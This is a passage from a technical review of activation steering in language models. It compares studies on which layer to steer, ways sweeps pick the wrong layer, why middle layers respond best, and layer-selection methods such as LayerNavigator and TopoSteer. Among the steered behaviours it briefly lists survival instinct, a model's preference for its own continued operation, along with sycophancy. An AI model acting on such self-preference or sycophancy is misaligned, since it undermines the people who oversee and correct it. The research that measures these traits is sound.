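Within one model and one study, the best layer changes little between behaviours. In the three 32-layer models Raj tested, layer 13 was best in 15 of 21 cases. The exceptions included survival instinct, a preference for the model's own continued operation, for which the best layer was 11 in Llama 2 and 15 in Mistral.

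The disagreements between studies are larger. Liu and colleagues chose layer 11 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 8 for Llama-3.1-8B, while Raj chose layers 17 to 19 for Qwen and 12 to 16 for Llama. The two studies used very different methods. Raj took vectors from the position of the answer and steered only the reply, while Liu and colleagues averaged activations over written rationales and steered both prompt and reply. Neither study tested how these differences affect which layer works best, so a layer number from another paper is only a rough guide, even for the same model.

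Some behaviours and models fall outside the usual range. Turner and colleagues' praise vector worked well at layer 6 of 48. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports deeper best layers, at depths between 0.48 and 0.74, in three models that process several kinds of input, such as text and images. Some behaviours may have no good layer. According to Bas and Novak, Tan and colleagues found that many behaviours could not be steered at any layer or strength.

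### How much a poor layer costs

Steering sometimes works well only in a narrow range of layers. Liu and colleagues measured how much a model's choices changed between the strongest negative and strongest positive coefficients, using only coefficient ranges in which fewer than 1% of answers were unreadable. Across five styles in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layers 8 to 12 changed the share of answers choosing a given option by 82 to 89 percentage points on average. After layer 14, the change was below 30 points.

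Jeong and colleagues found a similar concentration. A judge model rated how much each message resembled a real user's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Messages averaged 1.51 without steering. At the highest strength, steering at layer 11 raised this to 3.76, but the average over all layers was only 2.01. A layer picked at random would therefore give, on average, less than a quarter of the gain from layer 11.

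*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the effect spread over neighbouring layers, and it selects a block of five layers instead of a single one. Being one or two layers off within a good region should therefore matter much less than missing the region.

A layer chosen on one task can fail on another. Raj chose layers using multiple-choice questions, then had a judge rate free-text answers from 0 to 4. Steering worked as intended for sycophancy, where the average score was 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For refusal, positive steering gave 2.51, slightly below the unsteered score of 2.62. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

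### How a sweep can choose the wrong layer

The most common mistake is to choose the layer at one coefficient and tune the coefficient afterwards. Suppose layer 10 has an effect of 0.30 at a coefficient of 1 and at most 0.35 at any coefficient, while layer 20 has an effect of 0.10 at 1 and 0.60 at 4. A sweep at a coefficient of 1 would favor layer 10, where later tuning can't raise the effect above 0.35. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) follows this order, scanning layers with coefficients between −1 and 1 before refining the coefficient at the best layer. Raj's second stage reduces the problem but misses any good layer more than four layers from the first choice.

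Activations usually have larger norms in late layers, so even a wide grid of raw coefficients can be too narrow there. Khan and colleagues found that at layer 36 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, most of the features they tested needed coefficients beyond their grid.

The same limitation may have affected Liu and colleagues' results. They steered Llama-3.1-8B using vectors of length 1 and coefficients from −5 to 5. At layer 8, where the average activation norm was 10.45, the largest coefficient gave a relative strength of 0.48. If the norm grew with depth, the same coefficient was relatively weaker at later layers, which could explain part of the drop after layer 14.

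If the best value in a sweep is at the edge of the range tested, the range was probably too narrow. The coefficients that Liu and colleagues selected for Qwen2.5-32B, −100 and 150, were the smallest and largest they tried. Turner and colleagues usually searched layers 6 to 24, and two of their four vectors worked best at those limits. Their results support using early and middle layers but provide little evidence about the second half of GPT-2-XL.

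Skipping layers saves compute but can hide a narrow peak or dip. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered Gemma-2-27B only at layers 10, 22 and 34, because no other layers had sparse autoencoders available. A region of five layers, the width of layers 8 to 12, could fall entirely between two of those. Skipping layers is safer in a first pass if a second pass tests every layer around the best result.

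Some studies don't sweep layers. Bas and Novak took their method from Chen and colleagues' (2025) work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, and used layer 15 throughout. Raj swept layers in the instruction-tuned version of Bas and Novak's model and found that the best layer ranged from 12 to 16 depending on the behaviour. Some of the differences Bas and Novak found between kinds of behaviour may therefore reflect how well layer 15 suited each kind.

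Measuring how well a classifier can read a concept from each layer's activations cannot replace a steering sweep. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the classifier's score varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three eighths of the model's depth upwards. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, the best layer for reading ranged from 0.29 of the model's depth to the last layer, a much wider range than for steering.

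Broken output can also look like successful steering. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an unreadable answer counted as not choosing the option, so if negative steering destroyed the output, the option's share fell to zero and the layer appeared to control the behaviour perfectly. Several early layers looked good for this reason until the researchers limited the share of unreadable answers.

Layers can also differ in how much steering them damages the model. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) compared steering every layer with steering all but the first and last. Leaving them out weakened the intended effect but improved perplexity and MMLU scores. Raj considered capability only after fixing the layer, so a layer with a slightly smaller effect and much less damage could not be chosen. When Raj allowed a loss of at most one percentage point on any of three benchmarks,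 32 of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction were left with no steering. Some of them might have had a usable setting at another layer.

When a sweep tests many layers or coefficients, the best score may be partly luck, so the reported score should come from new data. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* acknowledges a related bias. It used layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B because self-correction, the behaviour under study, was more common there. For Llama-3.3-70B, it used layer 33 of 80 instead of layer 50, where the sparse autoencoder had been trained, because the results were better. The researchers made that choice before their main experiments, which limits the bias but doesn't remove it.

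### Sweeps at equal relative strength

Raw coefficients do not fully explain why middle layers work best. Jeong and colleagues scaled the vector to each token's norm, so every layer received the same relative strength, and the effect still peaked at layers 11 to 13. Two other models showed a similar pattern.

Raj also tested seven depths between 0.25 and 0.75 at the same relative strength, 0.20, adding a vector for one behaviour and measuring its effect on the other six. Averaged over the four models, steering changed the probability of the other behaviours' answers by about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 and by 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. Steering at the same relative strength can therefore change a model's answers several times as much at one depth as at another, but these are side effects, so they don't show where intended steering works best.

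Comparing layers at equal strength is fairer than comparing them at an equal raw coefficient, but each layer may still have its own best strength. The difference-of-means vector may also be worse at some layers than others, so a poor result could mean either that the layer is hard to steer or that its vector is bad.

### Vectors trained separately at each layer

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by training the vector. They froze the model, added a vector at one layer, and used reinforcement learning to adjust it, starting from zero, so that the model solved more mathematics problems. Training determined both the vector's direction and its length, so each layer had its own strength. They repeated this for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the results with full fine-tuning, which changes all the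 model's weights.

The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks. "Sampled" means the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, as it did during training. "Greedy" means it always takes the most probable token. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Setting | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
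| First layer | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 43.9 (layer 15) | 24.7 (layer 9) | 26.6 (layer 10) |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Worst single layer | 20.9 (layer 23) | 31.4 (layer 23) | 14.7 (layer 31) | 21.3 (layer 28) |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

With sampling, a single vector recovered between 71% and 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning at 25 of Qwen's 28 layers, all except 23, 24 and 27. In Llama, a single vector recovered at least 57% at every layer except the last. Early and late layers that would do badly in an ordinary sweep can therefore support strong steering if the vector suits them.

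Part of this gain comes from making the output less random, since greedy decoding alone raised the unsteered scores by about ten points. When Sinii and colleagues tested the same vectors with greedy decoding, the advantage of the middle layers became clearer in Llama. Layers 5 to 15 recovered about half of the fine-tuning gain on average, while layers 17 to 31 recovered only about a sixth. At layer 28, accuracy was 0.2 points below the unsteered model's. In Qwen, even the worst layer recovered almost a third of the gain.

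With sampling, steering Qwen at layer 23 raised accuracy from 14.3% to 20.9%, but the unsteered model reached 24.8% with greedy decoding. Turning off random sampling would therefore have worked better than steering at that layer.

Qwen also has two good regions separated by a dip. Accuracy with sampling was 35.5% at layer 22, about 21% at layers 23 and 24, and 38.2% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the dip to the normalization at the input of layer 25. When they trained a vector just after the normalization instead of before it, most of the drop in accuracy disappeared. A sweep of layers 4, 9, 14, 19 and 24 would have landed in the dip at layer 24 and made the whole end of the model look unsuitable.

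A last-layer vector can score well largely by changing how the answer begins. In Qwen, the last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt, without any steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

These experiments concern mathematics, and a vector for refusal or sycophancy might behave differently. Training also takes far more compute than subtracting two averages. Still, the results suggest that the narrow regions in ordinary sweeps partly reflect the vectors and strengths used. In all three studies that tested both families, the best layer is deeper in the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 models than in Llama-3.1-8B. The gap ranges from 0.14 of the depth in Liu and colleagues' sweep to almost 0.3 in Sinii and colleagues' sampled results, so a layer that works in Llama is probably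 too early to start with in Qwen2.5.

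## Why middle layers respond best

Layer sweeps show where steering works, but not why other layers respond less well. A poor layer can also fail in more than one way. In *TopoSteer* (2026), steering Llama-8B-Instruct at early layers changed its performance little, steering at layer 15 improved it, and steering at other layers made it worse. The advantage of middle layers has four main explanations, which can all be partly true but predict different results.

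| Explanation | Prediction | How far the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers have not formed the concept | Steering fails before the layer where the concept appears | Well for difference-of-means vectors, but trained vectors can work early |
| Late layers leave too little computation | Blocking the response of later layers removes the effect | Partly, and it depends on what the vector is meant to change |
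| Activations are larger in late layers | The peak disappears at equal relative strength | It distorts sweeps with raw coefficients but does not explain the peak |
| Extracted vectors are worse at some layers | A better vector makes a poor layer work | Strongly for mathematics, with little evidence for other behaviours |

### Whether early layers have formed the concept

According to this explanation, early layers are still processing individual words and do not yet represent concepts such as honesty, so an honesty vector added there would have little effect on the layers that follow.

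In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven chat models to report whether a concept vector had been added to their activations, and which concept it was. To make each vector, they took the activation at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about courage" and subtracted the average activation for 152 everyday words. Gemma 2 9B reported 12% of injections when the vector was added at 25% of the model's depth, and 88% at 50%. They attribute the low rate at the earlier layer to the model not yet having formed the concepts there.

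The paper also reports a second experiment, in which they trained and tested a model separately at each depth. The results differ considerably.

| Injections reported at a depth of | 25% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first experiment | 12% | 88% | 91% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B, second experiment | 44% | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, second experiment | 35% | 35% | 88% | 77% |

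The 44% is meaningless because that version of Gemma also reported an injection on every prompt without one. So in both experiments, Gemma could not reliably detect vectors at 25% depth. The Llama results are harder to explain this way. Llama detected no more vectors at 50% depth than at 25%, yet in layer sweeps on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked best between those two depths. A vector can evidently change what a model writes at a layer where the model cannot be trained to report it well, so detection is only indirect evidence about steering.

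Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured the effect of steering directly, using questions with one-word answers. For example, to steer "2 + 5 =" toward "9", the vector was the mean activation on sums whose answer is 9 minus the mean on other sums, and the score was the rise in the probability of "9". In Gemma-2-2B, steering at early layers had no effect, even though a simple classifier could tell the two groups of prompts apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer.

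A classifier can exploit traces of the prompt's words, such as a country's name in a question about its language, so its success at the first layer doesn't show that the model has computed the answer by that layer. In a stricter test, a small network had to recover the exact answer token from the activation. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", it succeeded on 91% of prompts at layer 5. Information about the answer was therefore present well before the layers where steering worked, although perhaps not in a form that later layers could use.

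The clearest evidence against a strict version of this explanation comes from Sinii and colleagues, who trained a vector at the first layer of a Qwen model and recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning in mathematics. Early layers can therefore respond strongly to a vector, but subtracting one average activation from another there may not produce the right one.

### Whether late layers leave enough computation

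A vector added at one token reaches other tokens only through the attention of later layers. Those layers can also turn the added direction into something more complex, such as a different plan for the answer. A vector added after the last attention layer can affect only the next-token prediction at its own position, although the token chosen there then passes through every layer at the next step.

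*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this reasoning to choose layer 40, so that half the network comes after the point where the vector is added. The choice is sensible, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is correct.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports better results at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B than at layer 50. It hypothesizes that steering at the earlier layer leaves more computation to process the disturbance and possibly correct it. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results and give no scores.

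The researchers also counted self-correction as a good result. If the hypothesis is right, the extra layers helped the model resist the vector, so someone who wants steering to succeed could choose a later layer instead.

Having more layers after the intervention is not always an advantage, because later layers may erase the change. *Stories in Space* (2026) used the weights of a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) as a steering vector at one layer and found no change in behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers. The researchers suspected self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a disturbance. When they steered a range of layers instead, the effect lasted until the output.

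#### Tests that block or bypass later layers

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested the role of later layers more directly, using the version of Gemma 2 9B they had trained to report injections. They added a vector at layer 28, then replaced the outputs of later attention layers with those from an unsteered run. This is a form of activation patching, which swaps part of one run's activations into another to see what depends on them. The table shows the probability of reporting an injection, averaged over vectors for anger, fear and love.

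| Attention layers held at their unsteered outputs | Probability of reporting an injection |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| 29–30 | 0.49 |
| 29–34 | 0.45 |
| 29–37 | 0.42 |
| 29–41 | 0.37 |
| No vector added | 0.35 |

The effect falls gradually and nearly vanishes when no later attention layer can respond. No single layer is responsible, as the explanation predicts.

They also tried skipping the intermediate layers. Adding the original vector directly at layer 41, the last layer, gave a probability of 0.33, about the same as random noise of equal length (0.31). They then estimated what the vector would have become after passing through the intermediate layers. Adding this estimate at layer 41 gave 0.50, the same as a normal steered run. The intermediate layers had therefore rotated the vector into a direction that was effective at the last layer, and steering could work without them if the added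 vector already pointed in that direction.

These results come from a model trained to describe injections in words, and that training had changed the later layers. The untrained model transformed vectors in a similar way, but the directions it produced did not make the trained model report an injection. So ordinary steering may depend on later layers to a different degree. Gemma still reported at least 87% of injections at 83% depth, where only about seven layers remain, so detection did not require as many as 13 more layers.

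#### When late layers work better

The amount of computation a vector needs depends on what it has to change. Billa found that vectors for one-word factual answers worked only at late layers. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, adding a vector for Paris at layer 22 changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". The same procedure at layer 13 had no effect. In a 16-layer OLMo model, the procedure worked at layer 13 but not at layer 8.

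To explain this, Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. On all five kinds of question, the logit lens never produced the correct answer in layers 0 to 15 of Gemma, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. A late vector that points towards "Paris" in the output matrix directly raises the probability of that word, so the model doesn't need to work out a plan. Refusal involves more than one word, and in Billa's demonstration with a small Llama model, a refusal vector did work at the middle layer.

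A large change in the output also may not be the intended one. Billa added tiny random vectors at each layer and measured how much the logits changed per unit of added length. In the arithmetic task, this sensitivity fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, while logit lens accuracy rose from 0% to 64%. Across layers, sensitivity to random vectors had a correlation of −0.99 with the effect of the real vector. In this task, passing through more layers amplified disturbances but did not turn them into the correct answer.

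The position of the steered token also matters. *Line of Sight* (2025) steered models that describe images by adding vectors at the image tokens, and found that the effect weakened with depth. The researchers proposed that this happens because late layers no longer use those tokens. To check this, they set the activations of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time and measured how coherent the descriptions remained. Steering at a late layer may therefore have little effect even if more layers follow, because those layers don't read the steered tokens.

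### Whether larger activations account for the peak

If late layers did badly only because a raw coefficient is relatively weaker there, the middle-layer peak would disappear when every layer received the same relative strength.

Middle layers still respond best when steering strength is scaled to the norm of the activations. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* steered all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, one at a time, towards joy, anger or sadness. The highest strength was 0.12 times each token's norm at every layer. The effect was close to zero at layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27, and it peaked at layer 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness. At layer 18, the probability that a separate classifier assigned to joy rose by 0.19 on average. Jeong and colleagues' sweep at equal relative strength also peaked in the middle.

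Rescaling the vector to match larger activations may also make late steering more harmful, possibly because later layers dilute a vector added early, whereas one added late reaches the final normalization at nearly full strength. But in the main four-condition comparison of *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, at a strength of 0.12, late steering was weak and no outputs broke down, even with steering at the last layer. Whether late layers break down sooner at higher relative strengths remains conjecture.

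### Whether the vectors are at fault

A difference-of-means vector is an estimate, and it may be better at some layers than at others. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* computed 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer and measured how closely their directions agreed. Layers with closer agreement were more likely to steer well at a suitable coefficient. When the vectors point in different directions, their average contains less of the concept and more of whatever else varied between the examples.

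*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that success also depends strongly on which text and token positions supply the activations for the vector. Activations worked best when they came from points where the model was about to carry out the behaviour. The presence of the target answer in the text was a less reliable guide. If the model prepares an action mainly in its middle layers, a vector taken from them will have an advantage that has little to do with how well those layers respond to steering. This link to depth is an inference, because the paper compares sources of activations and does not try to explain why a particular layer works best.

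Random controls cannot show whether steering fails at a layer because the vector was badly estimated or because no vector can steer the model there. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* states that its random controls rule out poor vector quality, but they show only that the emotion vector at layer 27 had no more effect than a random vector of the same length, which would happen in either case.

Training a new vector at each layer separates the two possibilities. In Sinii and colleagues' experiments, this made early and late layers far more effective. Vectors added at different layers, except the last, shifted the final residual stream in similar directions, with a cosine of at least 0.75 between any two. But Sinii and colleagues conclude from further tests that the vectors rely on different learned mechanisms and that an early vector does not simply turn into a later one.

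For mathematics, then, the vectors cause much of the weakness of early and late layers in ordinary sweeps. The remaining differences, such as Llama's poor results after layer 17 with greedy decoding, need another explanation.

### Why the most readable layer may not be the best to steer

Many researchers train a probe at each layer and steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate. A probe can find a direction that separates two sets of activations even if the model doesn't use that direction. Steering works only if the direction affects later computation.

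A direction that detects a concept well can steer poorly. Suppose an activation has two entries, and each is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 in the first entry and 0.2 in the second. Later layers use only the first entry. A probe that uses only the first entry is right 84% of the time, and one that uses only the second is almost always right. The best probe that uses both gives the second entry 25 times as much weight. If its weights are scaled to make a steering vector of length 1, the vector's first entry, the only one that affects the output, is just 0.04. The first entry of a difference-of-means vector of the same length is 0.71, because that method ignores the noise.

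Steering can also be applied at too late a layer. Once earlier layers have determined that a reply will be joyful, signs of joy may be spread throughout the activations and easy to read, but changing them may no longer change the reply's emotion. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* used the logit lens to trace this sequence in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Averaged over the emotions, steering worked best at layer 19. The probe reached 95% of its highest accuracy at layer 20, and the word for the emotion typically entered the 50 most likely tokens at layer 23. Probe accuracy kept rising until layer 27, where steering had no measurable effect.

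In the paper's interpretation, steering works best when the concept is stable but the model's next word is not yet fixed. The order of events fits this idea but doesn't prove it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that a large enough vector can determine the output even at the last layer.

To turn the idea into a prediction, the paper multiplies how readable a concept is by how many layers remain:

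$$\text{effect}(\ell)\;\propto\;\max\bigl(0,\;p(\ell)-\theta\bigr)\times\max\bigl(0,\;\ell_{\max}-\ell-\tau\bigr).$$

Here $p(\ell)$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$, $\ell_{\max}$ is the last layer, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds chosen separately for each model.

| Model | $\theta$ | $\tau$ | Predicted best layer | Measured best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
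| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The first two rows are weak support, because two adjustable numbers per model make it easy to match a single peak. The failure in MiniCPM is not decisive either, because the position of its measured peak may be largely noise. Steering this model towards joy at four layers at once had no clear effect.

A concept can also be readable without being steerable at any layer. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) examines errors on medical exam questions. A trained probe reached 81.5% accuracy at its best layer, while the logit lens reached only 58.6%, and steering failed to correct the errors. This fits Billa's view that a direction must line up with the model's output pathway.

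#### Two diffusion models with opposite results

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, compared two small diffusion language models, MDLM and SEDD. Both have the same 12-layer architecture and training text, but their training objectives differ. MDLM learns to fill in masked tokens, while SEDD learns to estimate ratios between the probabilities of possible texts. Zhou and colleagues steered each model's sentiment at three neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the share of positive texts changed between the lowest and highest coefficients.

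| Layers steered | MDLM | SEDD |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 74.2 points | 38.8 points |
| 7–9 | 70.3 points | not reported |
| 8–10 | 62.1 points | 90.8 points |
| 9–11 | 59.8 points | not reported |

In MDLM, probes read sentiment best at layers 8 to 11, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In SEDD, later layers were better for both. Zhou and colleagues attribute MDLM's pattern to distance from the output, because a vector added earlier passes through more layers that can amplify it. But SEDD has the same number of layers left after each intervention and steering it still worked better at later layers, so distance alone cannot be the cause.

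The difference between layers in MDLM is also modest. Probe accuracy was 84.7% at layer 8 and 84.0% at layer 7, and steering the last three layers still had about four fifths of the largest effect. The experiment did not equalize relative steering strength across layers, so the same coefficient may have steered later layers less strongly. That would also explain why steering them changed perplexity less.

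Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective determines whether reading and steering work best at different layers. Their results for LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, make this doubtful. LLaDA also learns to fill in masked tokens, but steering it worked best at layer 26 of 32, where probe accuracy was within 0.1 points of its peak. They count LLaDA as a mild case of the gap between reading and steering layers because its strongest individual features were at layer 14, but by the measure they used for MDLM, it behaves more like SEDD. The effect of the training objective is still a conjecture because so few models have been tested.

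## Predicting a good layer without trying them all

A layer selector ranks layers for steering without testing each one, because testing takes a lot of computation. In a 32-layer model, trying five coefficients at every layer with 50 prompts means generating 8,000 answers and scoring each with a judge model. Steering several layers at once makes the search far larger, since the same model has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 sets of three. *LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a selector is most needed for this larger search. According to the paper, a single layer is easy to choose with held-out data but gives limited control. Steering several layers promises more control, but there are too many subsets to test.

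Most selectors work from activations that the researcher has already recorded to build the steering vector, so they need no new text.

### Simple rules and their weaknesses

The simplest rule is to steer at a layer in the middle third of the model. This needs no data and agrees with many published sweeps. However, it would miss the best layers that Liu and colleagues found in two Llama-3.1 models, at 25% and 28% of the depth. It also fails for one-word facts, which Billa could steer only at late layers.

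Another rule is to pick the layer where the average activations of the two example sets are furthest apart. In raw units this favours late layers, because activation norms usually grow with depth. Dividing the distance by the norm removes this bias, but a large gap can still come from wording or format instead of the behaviour.

Many researchers train a probe at each layer and steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate. However, the best layer for reading a concept may not be the best layer for steering it. Accuracy can also be high at every layer, as Billa found, which makes it a poor way to choose between them. If ten layers all have a true accuracy of 95% and the researcher tests each probe on 200 examples, the standard error of each measurement is about 1.5 percentage points, so chance decides which layer scores highest.

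Accuracy is safer for ruling out layers than for ranking them. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses each layer's steering vector as a classifier and steers only the layers where its F1 score exceeds 0.7. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that show the behaviour) and recall (the share of examples showing the behaviour that the classifier flags). With equal numbers of both kinds of example, a classifier that flags everything scores 0.67, so the threshold removes only layers with almost no signal. The paper also computes F1 on the same data that produced the vector, which inflates the scores.

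Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, select layers with the discriminability index $d'$, which measures how well the two sets separate along the steering direction. In its usual form it is

$$d'=\frac{m_+-m_-}{\sqrt{(s_+^2+s_-^2)/2}},$$

where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average positions of the two sets along the steering vector and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are their standard deviations. It keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off. For two bell-shaped sets of equal width, a $d'$ of 4 corresponds to an accuracy of 97.7% and a $d'$ of 6 to 99.9%.

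Billa instead selects the layer where the logit lens most often gives the correct answer. This takes one pass over the prompts plus about 10% extra computation, roughly a thirtieth of the computation needed to steer at every layer of a 32-layer model. In Gemma-2-2B, the selected layer had at least 99.7% of the best layer's effect for four of five kinds of question. For geography, the selected layer was 25 instead of 22, and it had only 0.1% of the best layer's effect.

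Billa recommends giving up on difference-of-means steering if the logit lens is right less than 5% of the time at every layer. Measuring this accuracy requires questions with a single correct word, so the method can't directly rank layers for sycophancy or a writing style.

### LayerNavigator: separation plus agreement

LayerNavigator adds a second criterion to separation, which is whether the individual examples agree on the direction. (Prompt-boundary alignment, the layer score in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, uses agreement alone.) Each pair of examples gives two activations, and subtracting one from the other gives a difference vector $\delta_i$. The steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. A layer's score is

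$$S=D+C,\qquad D=\frac{B}{B+W},\qquad C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v\cdot\delta_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert}.$$

$D$ is discriminability, the share of the variance along $v$ that comes from the gap between the two sets. When the two sets are the same size, the variance between them is $B=(m_+-m_-)^2/4$ and the variance within them is $W=(s_+^2+s_-^2)/2$. Then $D=B/(B+W)=d'^2/(d'^2+4)$, so $D$ alone ranks layers exactly as $d'$ does. $C$ is consistency, the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences, which equals 1 if all the differences point the same way.

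*Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Le and Le, 2026) compared the layer LayerNavigator selects with the best layer from a full sweep. Le and Le then reworded the prompts used to build the vectors, using synonyms, typos and substituted words, and repeated the comparison. The table gives their results for difference-of-means vectors. Each cell lists results for three personas in this order: following a religion, conscientiousness and wanting to improve oneself.

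| Model | Layers from the best, original prompts | Layers from the best, reworded prompts | Layers the choice moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1.3, 3.3 | 6.7, 2.7, 6.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1, 1, 2 | 8.7, 15, 17 | 0.7, 3.0, 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1, 23, 1 | 4, 5, 18.7 | 6.3, 2.0, 4.3 |

With the original prompts, the chosen layer was within two layers of the best in eight of nine cases. The choice was much less reliable for vectors from principal component analysis, which takes the direction of greatest variation. For those vectors in Qwen3-14B, the chosen layer was 7 to 16 layers from the best.

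Rewording made the selector look worse partly because the best layer moved too. In Qwen3-14B, the selector's choice moved by at most 5 layers on average, while its distance from the best layer grew to as much as 17. The best layer must therefore have moved by at least 7 to 11 layers. The rewordings were also unusually harmful, because an automatic attack had searched for wordings that weakened steering while keeping the meaning. Distance in layers doesn't measure how much of the steering effect was lost, since two distant layers can steer almost equally well.

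### TopoSteer: the spread of the differences

*TopoSteer* scores a layer by how widely its difference vectors are spread. It standardizes the activations, subtracting the mean from each entry and dividing by its standard deviation, then computes the differences. It treats each difference as a point and finds the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of straight lines that connects all the points. The layer's score is the total length of these lines, and the method steers the layer with the highest score.

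Suppose two layers each have four two-dimensional difference vectors. To calculate $D$, suppose also that the two activations in each pair lie at plus and minus half their difference.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors | (4, 1), (4, −1), (2, 1), (2, −1) | (5, 2), (5, −2), (1, 2), (1, −2) |
| Steering vector (average) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Discriminability $D$ | 0.90 | 0.69 |
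| Consistency $C$ | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| LayerNavigator score | 1.83 | 1.38 |
| Tree length | 6 | 12 |

In layer A, the points are the corners of a square with sides of 2, and three sides are enough to connect them. In layer B the sides are 4, so the tree is twice as long. LayerNavigator would select layer A and TopoSteer layer B, although the steering vector is the same at both. (These tree lengths use the same scale for both layers. If each layer is standardized separately, as the method requires, the lengths become 6.5 and 8.4 and the order stays the same.)

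The paper proves the general version. If the averages of the two sets stay fixed while the variation between examples grows by a factor $\sigma$, the tree's length grows in proportion to $\sigma$, while discriminability falls as

$$D(\sigma)=\frac{B}{B+\sigma^2 W}.$$

Real layers also differ in other ways, so the two methods sometimes choose the same layer.

The proof shows that the rankings can differ, but not that a longer tree means better steering. If anything, the example suggests the opposite, because in layer B, adding (3, 0) to an example whose own difference is (1, 2) moves it three times as far as needed in the first entry and not at all in the second. The evidence for TopoSteer therefore has to come from its experiments.

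The paper also tests a variant that rescales every difference to length 1 before building the tree, so that only direction matters. A long tree then means that the examples' differences point in varied directions. The variant therefore favours layers with varied directions, which LayerNavigator's consistency term penalizes. This preference also conflicts with the finding in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that steering tends to work better at layers where the directions agree more closely.

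#### Results on five models

The experiments covered three Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models on six persona tasks with yes-or-no questions. Each task had about 700 pairs for building the vector and scoring the layers, and 100 other examples for testing. The coefficient was always 1. The table gives the average probability (%) of the answer that matches the persona, with one layer steered or three steered at once.

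| Model | Layers steered | No steering | Random layers | $D$ alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| | 3 | 66.7 | 73.4 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama 8B | 1 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| | 3 | 77.6 | 85.8 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 1 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
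| | 3 | 64.3 | 61.6 | 56.4 | 66.2 | 61.1 | 79.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 1 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| | 3 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 85.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 1 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| | 3 | 82.7 | 82.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 83.7 | 83.6 |

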